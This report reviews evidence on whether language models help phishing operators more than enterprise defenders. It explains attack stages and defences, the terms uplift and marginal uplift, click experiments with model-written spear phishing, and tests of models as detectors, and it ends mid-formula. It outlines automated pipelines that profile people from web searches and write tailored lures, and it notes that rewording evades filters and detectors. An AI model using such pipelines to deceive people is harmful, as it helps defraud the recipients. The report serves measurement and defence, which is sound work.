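# Do language models help phishing operators more than the companies defending against them? The evidence and how to measure it

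## How phishing works, how companies defend against it, and what uplift means

Phishing means sending deceptive messages, mostly by email, to obtain money, passwords or access to computer systems. The phishing operator is the person or group that sends them. The enterprise defender is an organisation's mail filters, security staff and trained employees taken together. *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research, repeats the common account that the first attack took place in 1995 on the internet service America Online. In generic phishing, the operator sends the same message to many people, such as a false invoice to every address on a list. In spear phishing, the operator tailors the message to its recipient, using what they can find out about that person's job, colleagues or current business.

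Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help both phishing operators and the companies defending against them. A model that can write a plausible business email can also check one for signs of phishing. Whether a model helps operators more than defenders depends on where in an attack each kind of help matters, and on which comparison we make.

### One attack, stage by stage

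Security researchers divide attacks into stages. *SOK* lists five for phishing, from reconnaissance to collecting what the victim gives away. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, uses seven stages from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. These also cover what an intruder does once inside.

An operator who wants money from a mid-sized manufacturer starts by choosing whom to write to and gathering public information, such as who runs the accounts department, which suppliers the company mentions in its press releases, and what its email addresses look like. The company can respond at this stage by publishing less. In its guidance *Phishing attacks*, last reviewed in February 2024, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies to ask what visitors to their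 websites need to know. This defence is limited because a company has to give its customers some information about itself.

The operator then writes the message. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of phishing text written by language models, breaks a message into four parts: a pretext (a false identity or situation), a requested action, cues that press the reader to comply (such as a deadline), and the link or other item that makes the action possible. To steal a password, the operator also needs a web page that imitates a real login page. The company can't defend itself at this stage because nothing has reached it yet. If the operator uses a language model that its developer runs as an online service, the developer can refuse or cut off access, but nobody can do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without supervision.

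A company's own defences begin when a message is delivered. Three technical standards check the sender: SPF lets the owner of an internet domain list the servers that may send its mail, DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message, and DMARC specifies whether the receiving server should quarantine or reject mail that fails the checks. Together they make it hard for an operator to forge a supplier's real address, but they don't stop mail from a similar-looking address that the operator has registered. Filters then examine the sending server, domain names and attachments, and look for known malicious software. According to the NCSC, if a filter moves everything suspicious to a junk folder, employees have more mail to manage and may still click on a bad link, but if it blocks everything suspicious, some legitimate mail is lost.

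When a message gets through, the employee who receives it may ignore it, report it or click. Many companies train staff with phishing simulations, which are harmless phishing emails they send to their own employees. The NCSC is sceptical of these simulations because no training can teach people to spot every attempt, and because employees who fear punishment stop reporting their mistakes. Reports matter because they start triage, in which security analysts sort reported messages and automatic alerts, decide which are real attacks, and look for other employees who received the same message.

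If the employee clicks and types in a password, multi-factor authentication prevents the operator from opening the account with the password alone, because it also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The equivalent check for a payment request is to call the supplier on a known number. An operator who gets past these checks can read the victim's mail, write to colleagues from the victim's account, or change the bank details on an invoice, which is one form of the fraud known as business email compromise. The company can then only contain the damage by limiting what each account can reach, checking logs for odd behaviour, forcing password changes, and cleaning infected machines.

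A language model could do some work for either side at most of these stages.

| Stage, and the defence that meets it | Possible help to the operator | Possible help to the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information; publishing less | Summarising public pages about staff and suppliers | Finding what the company exposes about itself |
| Writing; no company defence | Fluent text in any language, with a version for each recipient | Writing training material and simulations |
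| Delivery; sender checks and filters | None against sender checks, perhaps some against filters that judge wording | Judging a message by its meaning as well as its technical traces |
| Click or reply; employees' judgement, reports and triage | More persuasive text, and prompt answers to replies | Advising an employee who is unsure, and sorting reports |
| Stolen password or payment; multi-factor authentication and second-channel checks | Little from text alone | Noticing an unusual login or payment request |
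| Use of the access; containment | Searching stolen mail for valuable documents | Summarising the incident and drafting the response |

Sender checks and multi-factor authentication don't depend on how well a message is written, so better prose doesn't directly help an operator get past them. Language models can help mostly before the message arrives and after the account has been compromised. Rodriguez and colleagues list examples of misuse that fit this pattern, from an analysis of over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The examples include looking up a target organisation's personnel, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive, and identifying sensitive documents in large stores of data.

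### What each side can gain

A language model can help phishing operators in three separate ways. A larger share of their messages may succeed. They may send more messages per hour of work, which matters most for spear phishing, where tailoring each message used to be slow. People who previously lacked the skill or the language to run a campaign may now be able to run one.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by SaferAI, gives a way to separate these effects. It uses four quantities to estimate the yearly damage from a type of attack: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Success per message affects the chance of success, output per hour affects the number of attempts, and lower skill requirements largely affect the number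 of actors. A model can also increase the damage per success if it helps a thief find a valuable contract in a stolen mailbox or target richer victims.

The separation matters for measurement. Suppose an operator writes 10 tailored emails a day and gets one click. With a model, the same operator writes 100 emails a day of the same quality and gets ten clicks. The click rate is 10% in both cases, so an experiment that only compares click rates would find no effect. The benefit per message also depends on the operator's skill. A model that writes emails as well as an expert would help a beginner a great deal but wouldn't improve the expert's emails.

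British intelligence analysts expected the largest change among beginners. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a January 2024 forecast for the following two years, graded the expected help by type of attacker. For phishing and related deception, it gave highly capable states "uplift" and novice criminals "significant uplift (from low base)". The low base matters because a beginner who improves threefold may still be worse than a professional who has not improved. These grades were expert judgements about the near future, as are those in the NCSC's May 2025 follow-up, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It predicts that AI will increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques, and that few new ones will appear.

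Defenders could gain in similar ways. Filters may catch more phishing without blocking more legitimate mail, which is the counterpart of operators having more success per message. Analysts may get through more reports and alerts per hour. A firm without a security specialist may be able to do things that used to require one. This last gain depends on the firm having the tools, and in its 2025 assessment the NCSC saw only a "remote chance" of universal access to AI for defence by 2027. Operators can target the companies that lag behind.

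### Uplift, marginal uplift and net effect

Uplift is the change in an actor's results caused by access to a model. If a beginner's campaign draws 5 clicks per 1,000 delivered emails without a model and 20 with one, the uplift is 15 clicks per 1,000. Defenders can have uplift too. An analyst who correctly sorts 40 reports an hour alone and 60 with a model has an uplift of 20 reports an hour.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word presumes improvement, when access to a model may also change nothing or make people perform worse. The paper also criticises organisations' inconsistent use of the word, and says that OpenAI, which rarely uses it, has meant the change from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. It recommends stating each time who had access to what, which outcome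 changed, by how much, and compared with what alternative. The description should also cover safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) subtracts the risk that exists without an AI assistant from the risk with the assistant deployed and its safeguards working.

Marginal uplift is the uplift a model gives beyond what already available models give. Suppose the same beginner could already get 18 clicks per 1,000 with a free model. A new model that raises the figure to 20 has an uplift of 15 and a marginal uplift of 2. Marginal uplift seems the fairer measure for deciding whether to release the new model, since the beginner would still get the other 13 clicks from the free model if the new one were withheld.

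Comparing each new model only with existing models can hide a serious increase in total risk. If five successive models each add 2 clicks per 1,000, each increase looks unimportant, but the total is 10. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls relying on this comparison alone a slippery slope, above all for open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw once people have copies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers choose different baselines (human performance, their own previous model, a competitor's), so total risk can rise gradually without any developer's comparison showing it. The term "marginal risk" also varies in meaning. Murray and colleagues use it for the difference from a world practically without AI, which is closer to plain uplift. Reporting both marginal risk and plain uplift, each with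 its baseline, would be sensible but is not yet common practice. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

Neither figure accounts for the other side's response. The net effect is the difference in successful attacks between when both operators and defenders have the model and when neither does. Suppose a company suffers 10 successful attacks a year when neither side has a model, and would suffer 16 if only the operators had one. If the company's own use of the model cuts the number to 9, the net effect is −1, despite the large uplift to the operators. If the company adopts the model late or uses it badly, and the number falls only to 13, the net effect is +3.

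Military scholars have long discussed a related idea, the offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes as a comparison of what each side must invest to win. The debate over language models has often left out defence. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out that mail filters act on phishing whether a person or a model wrote it, and asks analysts to count both existing defences and the new ones that models make possible. By that standard, it found that a 2023 analysis of spear phishing by Hazell gave no account of existing defences and no evidence of marginal risk, the danger that open models add. It considered the analysis insufficient to show such a risk, but did not call it wrong.

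Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) compared AI's influence on attack and defence across all of cybersecurity in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. They judged the influence on defence to be smaller, and expected attackers to benefit more in the short term. But their main scale grades each type of attack and defence by how widely AI is used in it, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use. It doesn't measure changes in the number of successful attacks, so their verdict is a reasonable expectation about the net effect rather than a measurement of it.

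### Why a click rate and a detection rate do not subtract

Most of the available numbers are click rates, detection rates or false positive rates. The click rate is the share of recipients who follow the link. The detection rate is the share of phishing messages that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it wrongly flags. Comparing one model's click rate with another model's detection rate doesn't show whether operators or defenders benefit more, because the first is a share of recipients and the second is a share of phishing messages.

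The NCSC recounts a real case in which a financial company with about 4,000 employees was sent 1,800 emails carrying malicious software. A filtering service stopped 1,750, a detection rate of 97.2%. Employees clicked on 14 of the 50 that reached inboxes, a click rate of 28% of delivered emails, or 0.8% of emails sent. On 13 of the 14 occasions, the software failed because the devices were up to date. The software infected one machine, but the company's defences detected and blocked its attempt to connect to the attacker, and staff cleaned the machine within hours. The conversion rate, the share of clicks that end in a gain for the attacker, was apparently zero.

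Subtracting the 28% click rate from the 97.2% detection rate is meaningless because the detection rate is a share of all phishing emails that reached the filter, while the click rate is a share of the few that got past it. A one-point change in each rate also has a very different effect on the number of clicks. If the filter had missed 100 emails instead of 50, its detection rate would have fallen by only 2.8 points, to 94.4%, but clicks would have doubled from 14 to 28 at the same click rate. With the filter unchanged, the click rate would have had to rise by 28 points to produce the same increase.

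The false positive rate is the share of legitimate emails that a detector wrongly flags. A detector that flags every message has a perfect detection rate but is useless. At a company that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day, even a 1% false positive rate means 100 are wrongly flagged daily, including some orders and invoices.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports that 54% of recipients clicked in the group that received fully automated emails, and that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a detector, flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. These rates measure different things, so the 43-point difference between them is not the defender's lead. If a filter with that detection rate had screened the emails sent to those recipients, and if the emails it missed were as persuasive as the rest, about 1.5% of the emails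 sent would have led to a click. The second assumption is a big one, because the emails a detector misses may be the ones that look most like ordinary business, and people may click on those more often than average.

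## Experiments that count clicks on emails written by people and by models

In a click experiment, researchers send harmless phishing emails to real people and count how many follow the link. If one group receives emails written by a person and a comparable group receives emails written by a language model, the difference in click rates estimates how the model changes the chance that a message succeeds. The experiment doesn't measure the other two ways a model might help phishing operators, which are letting them send more messages per hour and making it easier for beginners to start.

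Researchers have counted clicks on phishing emails sent to volunteers and to staff at universities and companies. The volunteers clicked far more often than the staff. The results also differ on whether people or models write better phishing emails, partly because the human writers' tasks varied widely between experiments.

### Volunteers at universities

An early experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding and colleagues, 2024), tested emails from GPT-4, human writers and mixtures of the two on 112 participants. Skilled human writers seemed to do much better than GPT-4. The highest click rates were 79% for people who used known techniques of psychological manipulation and 44% for GPT-4, according to *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026).

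Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found no gap in a second experiment, published in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). This is the journal version of *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, the 2024 paper with the 54% click rate. They recruited 101 volunteers through flyers and university mailing lists and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers, who stated their affiliation and field of work, expected "targeted marketing emails" and didn't know that anyone would track their clicks.

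The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups. The first group received adapted spam, and the second received an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, a tool built on GPT-4o searched the web and wrote a profile of each person, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write them an individual email. For the fourth group, two of the researchers also checked Claude's emails and corrected them where they saw a need.

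The adapted spam drew 3 clicks from 26 people (12%), and the experts' email drew 13 from 24 (54%). Claude's unedited emails drew 14 clicks from 26 people (54%), and the edited ones drew 14 from 25 (56%). These counts are calculated from the published percentages. The rate for the edited emails is higher only because that group had one person fewer. The edits changed about half the emails in the group, mostly by a word or two.

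The authors conclude that Claude performed on par with human experts. With about 25 people per group, the data can't establish that. The standard error of the difference between two click rates p₁ and p₂, from groups of n₁ and n₂ people, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The standard error of the difference in click rates between Claude's unedited emails and the experts' email is 0.141, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points either way. The observed difference is 0.3 points, but an experiment of this size could produce that result even if Claude's true click rate were 25 points lower or higher than the experts'. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 760 people per group.

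The authors chose the sample size to detect a large difference, and it was adequate for that. The click rate for Claude's unedited emails was 42 percentage points higher than for the adapted spam, with a margin of error of 23 points.

A faulty link makes the experts' click rate harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link ran past the intended words and covered the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, or 73% (reported as 72%). The paper compares this with the 54% for the whole expert group and finds no statistically significant difference. But the whole group includes the 11 faulty emails, so the better comparison is with the 13 people whose email displayed correctly, five of whom clicked (38%). The gap between 73% and 38% could still be due to chance in such small groups. If the fault did attract clicks, though, the experts' intended email was weaker than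 54% suggests, and Claude's may have been more effective.

The human experts, who were the paper's authors, also had an easier task than that label implies, because they wrote only one email for the whole group. It greeted each recipient by name and offered a place on a cross-disciplinary research project, which suited students and researchers in almost any field. Claude's emails referred to each person's projects or interests. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the writer with the effect of closer tailoring. Tailoring probably helped, since in both Claude groups about 40% of the people who gave reasons said that personal relevance had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

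Human experts and Claude both reached 54% in this experiment, though the experts worked more slowly. The 12% belongs to the adapted spam, so "AI 54%, humans 12%" is a misquotation. The gap between 12% and 54% shows how much better well-aimed emails did than generic phishing with this audience.

The two experiments together also don't show how fast models improved. The gap between human writers' and models' click rates shrank from 35 points in the first experiment to almost nothing in the second, mostly because the human writers' rate fell by 25 points, from 79% to 54%. The models' rate rose by only 10, from 44% to 54%. People presumably didn't become worse at writing phishing emails within a year or two. The participants, the emails and the degree of tailoring all differed, so most of the narrowing may have nothing to do with the models.

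### Simulations with university and company staff

Organisations that already run phishing simulations can test thousands of people at once. For *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues worked with the security team of a large American public university. In lateral phishing, an operator takes over an employee's account and uses it to email that person's colleagues. To imitate this, the team sent each of 9,129 employees one email that appeared to come from an internal address and was exempt from the university's filters.

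A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote three emails from the same three briefs. The researchers then slightly adjusted the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation, while keeping the professional's style. The rates below are shares of emails sent.

| Brief | Clicks, human writer | Clicks, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Request from the recipient's supervisor | 334 of 1,541 (21.7%) | 318 of 1,490 (21.3%) |
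| University event for a solar eclipse | 106 of 1,591 (6.7%) | 153 of 1,479 (10.3%) |
| Job offer from an unfamiliar colleague | 68 of 1,520 (4.5%) | 73 of 1,508 (4.8%) |
| All three | 508 of 4,652 (10.9%) | 544 of 4,477 (12.2%) |

Overall, GPT-4 was ahead by 1.2 points, with a margin of error of 1.3. Bethany and colleagues mark this difference as statistically significant, but their test statistic of 1.84 is below the 1.96 needed for a two-sided test at the 5% level. "On par" is a fair description for these six emails. The result is compatible with no advantage for GPT-4 or with one of up to about 2.5 points, and the experiment was big enough to rule out the large differences in either direction that the experiment on 101 volunteers left open.

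The topic affected clicks far more than the writer did. The supervisor's request drew more than four times as many clicks as the job offer, whoever wrote the emails. The researchers had chosen all three topics with the security team, based on the team's experience of real attacks. The experiment therefore tests whether GPT-4 can write up a good idea as well as a professional can, but not whether GPT-4 would have found the idea.

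GPT-4's lead on the eclipse email is too large to be explained by chance differences in who received which version, but it comes from comparing one text from each writer. With more recipients, we could measure the click rates of those two texts more precisely, but we would still know little about how the next email from either writer would do. A general comparison of GPT-4 with professionals would need many emails from many professionals, and this experiment has only three emails from one professional.

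A click also doesn't necessarily lead to a loss. Of the 1,052 people who clicked, 463 (44%) entered data on the linked page. The share of all recipients who entered data was again similar for the two sources, at 5.4% for GPT-4's emails and 4.8% for the professional's.

An experiment in three Central European companies shows how much results can vary between employers. Between January and May 2024, their staff received 71,309 simulated phishing emails. Nearly half tested whether people scan QR codes. The rest allow a comparison between two kinds of email. One used a familiar pretext, a blocked account that the recipient must reactivate. For the other, the researchers gave public material about the company, such as its press releases and LinkedIn posts, to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. The model picked out subjects that the company cared about and wrote an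 invitation to a staff survey. Everyone at a company who received the invitation got the same text, so it was tailored to the company rather than to each recipient.

| Company | Blocked account, human-written: clicks | Staff survey, GPT-3.5 Turbo: clicks | Reported as suspicious (human, model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitality, 50 to 250 employees | 2 of 21 (10%) | 8 of 18 (44%) | no figures by type of email |
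| Finance, about 1,500 employees | 12 of 567 (2.1%) | 125 of 589 (21.2%) | 43%, 31% |
| Manufacturing, over 30,000 employees | 936 of 17,751 (5.3%) | 499 of 17,753 (2.8%) | 17%, 9% |

At the finance company, the model's email drew ten times as many clicks as the human one, and at the manufacturer it drew about half as many. Across all three companies, the click rate was 3.4% for the model's emails and 5.2% for the human email. These averages mostly reflect the manufacturer, which received 97% of the emails, and they hide the opposite result at the finance company. The experiment can't show why the effect changed direction, because the companies differed in language, training and industry, and the model wrote a different invitation for each.

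The two emails had different topics as well as different writers, so these figures don't isolate the model's contribution. Defenders' triage starts with reports from staff. At the finance company, 20 people reported the blocked-account email for every one who clicked on it, but only about 1.5 reported the survey invitation for every click, so the survey invitation would have given a security team much less warning per victim. Employees may simply have learnt to recognise blocked-account emails, which are among the oldest tricks in phishing.

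### Tailored emails at a German university

Czybik and colleagues ran by far the largest of these experiments on spear phishing, with 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig. They searched the web for each employee's email address and found some public information on 4,010 people. Small open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then turned each person's search results into a profile, chose a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and wrote an email. The final text came from Microsoft's Phi-4, which the researchers had trained further on fictitious examples from GPT-4o.

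They compared these emails with three other kinds. A senior researcher with experience in phishing wrote 100 tailored emails, using the same senders and the same kind of public information. GPT-4o wrote a generic invitation to a survey about the university's internal communication. The third kind was a generic password email, which the researchers adapted from a template in the university's earlier training.

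The headline click rates are 10.0% for emails that the model tailored, 24.2% for those that the researcher tailored, and about 4% for generic phishing. The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the other rates are shares of emails delivered, and up to a fifth of the generic emails never arrived because the addresses were out of date or wrong. Per delivered email, the model's rate is 330 of 3,177, or 10.4%. The paper's detailed results also mix the two measures, since the combined rates for staff with public information are shares of emails sent but are captioned as shares of emails delivered.

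This slip changes little, but a second problem affects the main result. The paper reports that personalisation by language models raised the click rate 2.74-fold. That number matches the click rate for all tailored emails, including the researcher's, divided by the rate for all generic emails. Leaving out the researcher's emails reduces it to 2.6. More importantly, the tailored and generic emails went to different populations. The 3,731 employees without public information could only receive generic emails, so none of them are in the tailored group, and they make up most of the generic group. They may differ from their colleagues in many other ways; for example, some of their accounts may have been hardly in use.

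Fortunately, the researchers had anticipated this. They picked 600 of the people with public information at random and sent them generic emails. That allows a fair comparison within the same population, here per delivered email:

| Public information about the recipient | Tailored by the model | Generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
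| Much | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

Tailoring by the model multiplied clicks by about 1.8. The 95% confidence interval is 1.2 to 2.5, so a real increase is very likely, but a 2.74-fold increase is unlikely. Staff without public information clicked on only 3.6% of the generic emails delivered to them, so including these staff made the increase look larger.

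The figure of 1.8 depends on what counts as generic phishing. The gain is 2.1-fold over the password email, which resembled earlier training emails at the same university that had given staff practice in spotting it. The gain over GPT-4o's survey invitation is 1.5-fold, with an interval from just under 1 to 2.4, which doesn't quite rule out no gain. A good generic email may provide much of the benefit.

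The people with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on a tailored email. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models, given more material, paraphrased it and lost the details that would have made the email convincing. Their measurements support this only weakly, since the typical email to the best-documented group reused 17% of the words in the recipient's profile, against 18% in the other groups. People with a large public presence may also be more careful, although they clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else did. Neither explanation is secure, because there were only ten clicks in that comparison.

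The researcher's emails drew clicks much more often than the model's. Of the 99 that arrived, 24 drew a click, and even the low end of the confidence interval (17% to 34%) is well above the model's 10.4%. The researcher's 100 recipients were a random sample of the people with public information, so the comparison is fair in that important respect. The researcher spent only seven minutes on each email, five on research and two on writing.

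The models still drew more clicks per hour. The researcher took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, which drew about two clicks per hour of work. The models, running on one graphics card, produced an email every 45 seconds and needed almost no human labour. At their lower click rate, that comes to about eight clicks per hour of computing. An operator with thousands of addresses would therefore prefer the models, but one with a single valuable target would be better off with the researcher, whose emails were more likely to be clicked.

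### What people say they would do

Sending very personal deceptive emails to people who haven't agreed to receive them raises ethical problems, so some researchers instead ask volunteers whether they would click. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, had 25 people each rank 12 text messages written for them. GPT-4 wrote some of the messages from a simple prompt, and students without experience in phishing wrote the others under time pressure. The participants then marked the point in their ranking above which they would click. They said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students'.

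The paper describes this difference as uncertain. By a rough calculation, if GPT-4 and the students had each written half of the 300 messages and every judgement had been independent, the 7-point difference would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The judgements were not independent, because 25 participants each judged 12 messages. Still, of these experiments, the pilot comes closest to testing beginners, for whom the NCSC expected the largest uplift. If GPT-4 helps beginners a great deal, a pilot this small might have missed it.

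*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey by some of the same researchers, tests how much personal detail helps. In it, 180 working adults in the United States rated phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of information about them. The first level included only their workplace. The second added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague and a shared project. The odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each added level, roughly doubling from the first level to the last.

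This seems to contradict the results from Braunschweig, where more information went with fewer clicks. The source of the information may explain the difference. The survey's participants had supplied their own details, which were therefore mostly correct. In Braunschweig, the models had to extract details from web pages and sometimes mixed up people with similar names. Participants in the survey said that wrong or vague details made them suspicious, so more information may help an operator only if it is accurate. In both experiments that measured stated intentions, however, participants knew they were judging phishing emails and may have behaved quite differently from people clearing a busy inbox.

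### Which human writers the models had to beat

Whether a model does "better than a human" depends on who wrote the human emails. The experiments used a communications professional, phishing researchers who wrote one email for a whole group, a phishing researcher with seven minutes per recipient, and students in a hurry. None used a working criminal. Czybik and colleagues treat their researcher's 24.2% as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve, but a person who spends an hour on each recipient might do better, and so might a better model.

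Time is as important as skill. When two researchers from the experiment on 101 volunteers imitated their own tool by hand, they needed about 34 minutes per person for research and writing, nearly five times as long as the researcher in Braunschweig took. A fair comparison would give both sides the same time, information and number of recipients, or would vary these and report how the result changes. The Braunschweig experiment comes closest, and in it the person clearly won. But it used small models, and in an informal trial by the same team, ChatGPT produced better profiles.

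None of the experiments measures uplift in the strict sense, because they compare emails from a model with emails from a person. A real operator with access to a model could use its text, improve it, or ignore it and write something better. The group with human corrections in the experiment on volunteers comes closest to this, but there the model wrote first and experts checked its work. To measure uplift for beginners, an experiment would give a random half of them a model, let all of them plan and write their own emails, and count the clicks on each half's emails.

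### Why the click rates differ so much

Click rates for model-written emails range from under 3% at the manufacturer to 54% among the volunteers. Most of this variation comes from how the researchers set up the experiments.

| Experiment | What recipients knew | Filters | Model that wrote the emails | Click rate for the model's emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Had volunteered, expected marketing emails | Passed ordinary filters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% of emails sent |
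| Bethany and colleagues | Regular simulations, no date given | Bypassed | GPT-4 | 12% of emails sent |
| Finance company | Regular simulations | Company's own simulation system | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21% of emails sent |
| Manufacturer | Regular simulations | Company's own simulation system | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% of emails sent |
| Czybik and colleagues, tailored emails | Warning and training material a week before | Bypassed | Phi-4, further trained | 10% of emails delivered |

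Recruitment probably explains much of the 54% click rate. The volunteers had just told researchers what they worked on and were expecting emails that matched, so a stranger's email about their field was less surprising than it would be to an employee on an ordinary day. Heiding and colleagues had expected fewer than 5% to click on the adapted spam, but 12% did. If the setting raised all the rates, the differences between groups may still be roughly right, but 54% would overstate the share of a company's staff who would click.

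Warnings, by contrast, lower click rates. A week before the first email, everyone in Braunschweig received notice of a phishing exercise, with training material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people without a warning clicked more often, and argue that their own rates are therefore a lower bound. That is plausible for the rates, but it doesn't follow that the measured gain from tailoring is also a lower bound. If the warning mainly reminded people of familiar tricks such as password emails, it would have reduced clicks on generic phishing more than on tailored emails, making the gain look larger than it normally would be.

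In Braunschweig and at the American university, the emails bypassed the filters, so the click rates describe messages that have reached an inbox. A real operator's clicks per email sent also depend on how many emails get through. The volunteers' emails did go through their email providers' ordinary filters, but only after the researchers had dropped or reworded versions that filters had blocked in trial runs.

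Sender and topic can change the rate by a factor of four or more, as the supervisor's request at the American university showed. In a questionnaire there, 34 people who had entered data gave the internal address as the strongest reason for trusting the email. In Braunschweig, every email came from outside the university. The rates at the two universities would have differed even with the same model and the same text.

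Some of the differences in click rates come only from whether the rate is based on emails sent or emails opened. At the finance company, 125 people clicked the link in the model's email, which is 21% of the emails sent but 31% of those opened. Czybik and colleagues cite the experiment as finding click rates above 30%. A rate based only on opened emails can make an email look very persuasive even if few people opened it.

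The age of the models is the hardest factor to assess. All of them date from before 2026, even those in papers published that year, and the September 2026 survey used GPT-4o. Their click rates can't be used as estimates for models available in December 2026. We also can't extrapolate from the older models to the newer ones, because no two experiments tested different models on comparable people with comparable emails. The two results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21% and 3%, are further apart than the results for GPT-4 and Phi-4. For the same reason, none of these experiments measures marginal uplift. Measuring it would require sending a new model's emails to a random half of a workforce and an older model's emails to the other half.

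## Tests of language models as phishing detectors

The click experiments began with an email already in someone's inbox. How many emails get that far depends on detectors, which can be language models. In the best recent tests, models flagged more than 90% of phishing emails. Researchers have measured much less carefully how often models flag legitimate mail, although that rate largely determines whether a company could use them. Detection rates can also fall steeply when someone rewords the emails or adapts them to the detector.

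### How a detection test works

Researchers collect emails and label each one as phishing or legitimate. The detector then scores how suspicious each email looks, for example from 0 to 100. The researchers choose a cut-off and count an email as flagged if its score is at or above it. Comparing the flags with the labels gives four counts: phishing emails flagged (true positives, TP) and missed (false negatives, FN), and legitimate emails flagged (false positives, FP) and passed (true negatives, TN). The detection rate is TP / (TP + FN), and the false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN).

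Lowering the cut-off score catches more phishing but also flags more legitimate mail, so both rates must be measured at the same cut-off. A good detector scores phishing so much higher than legitimate mail that a single cut-off separates them almost completely.

Accuracy, the share of all emails a detector classifies correctly, can be misleading. If 95% of the test emails are phishing, a detector that flags everything is 95% accurate.

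### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 381 emails

The test behind the 97.25% detection rate had almost exactly that mix. Heiding and colleagues tested two models on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. For each email, they gave the models the sender's address, subject and body, and asked for the likelihood, as a percentage, that it was suspicious. The cut-off was 50%. The models received no examples of phishing and no special training.

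| Emails | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: flagged (mean score) | GPT-4o: flagged (mean score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the volunteers | 51 | 100% (83) | 15% (32) |
| Written by five models for invented people | 250 | 100% (79 to 84) | 2% to 50% (24 to 50) |
| Ordinary phishing, mostly from public collections | 53 | 81% (76) | 69% (63) |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% (81) | 55% (52) |
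| Legitimate | 18 | 0% (15) | 11% (22) |

Claude missed ten emails, all ordinary phishing that the researchers had expected it to identify easily. GPT-4o flagged only about 18% of the 301 model-written emails. The cut-off doesn't seem to be the main reason, because GPT-4o gave the emails Claude had written for invented people a mean score of 24, against 22 for legitimate mail. A lower cut-off would probably have caught few of them without many false alarms. Both were leading models in 2024, but a company that chose GPT-4o would have let most of the model-written phishing through.

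Claude's perfect result on the 301 model-written emails is less impressive than the sample size suggests. One tool wrote all of them from the same instructions, and 250 of them were addressed to just 50 invented people, five emails each. If the emails shared some giveaway, Claude could have caught them all from that alone. It often listed the sender's address among its reasons. But GPT-4o was given the same addresses, so the giveaway can't have been obvious to every model.

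The wording of the question also affects detection. In a smaller test in the third quarter of 2024, the researchers gave five models 15 phishing emails and 5 legitimate ones. The models caught more phishing when asked how suspicious an email was than when asked what its intention was. Claude classified all 20 correctly when asked about suspicion. The paper concludes that the suspicion question does not increase false positives, but it also reports that Mistral's model produced many when asked it. Five legitimate emails are too few to settle whether the question increases false positives. The larger test used only the suspicion question, so it can't show how much of Claude's 97.25% was due to the wording.

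### What a false positive rate means for a company

Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails. If its true false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no errors in 18 independent emails is

(1 − f)¹⁸

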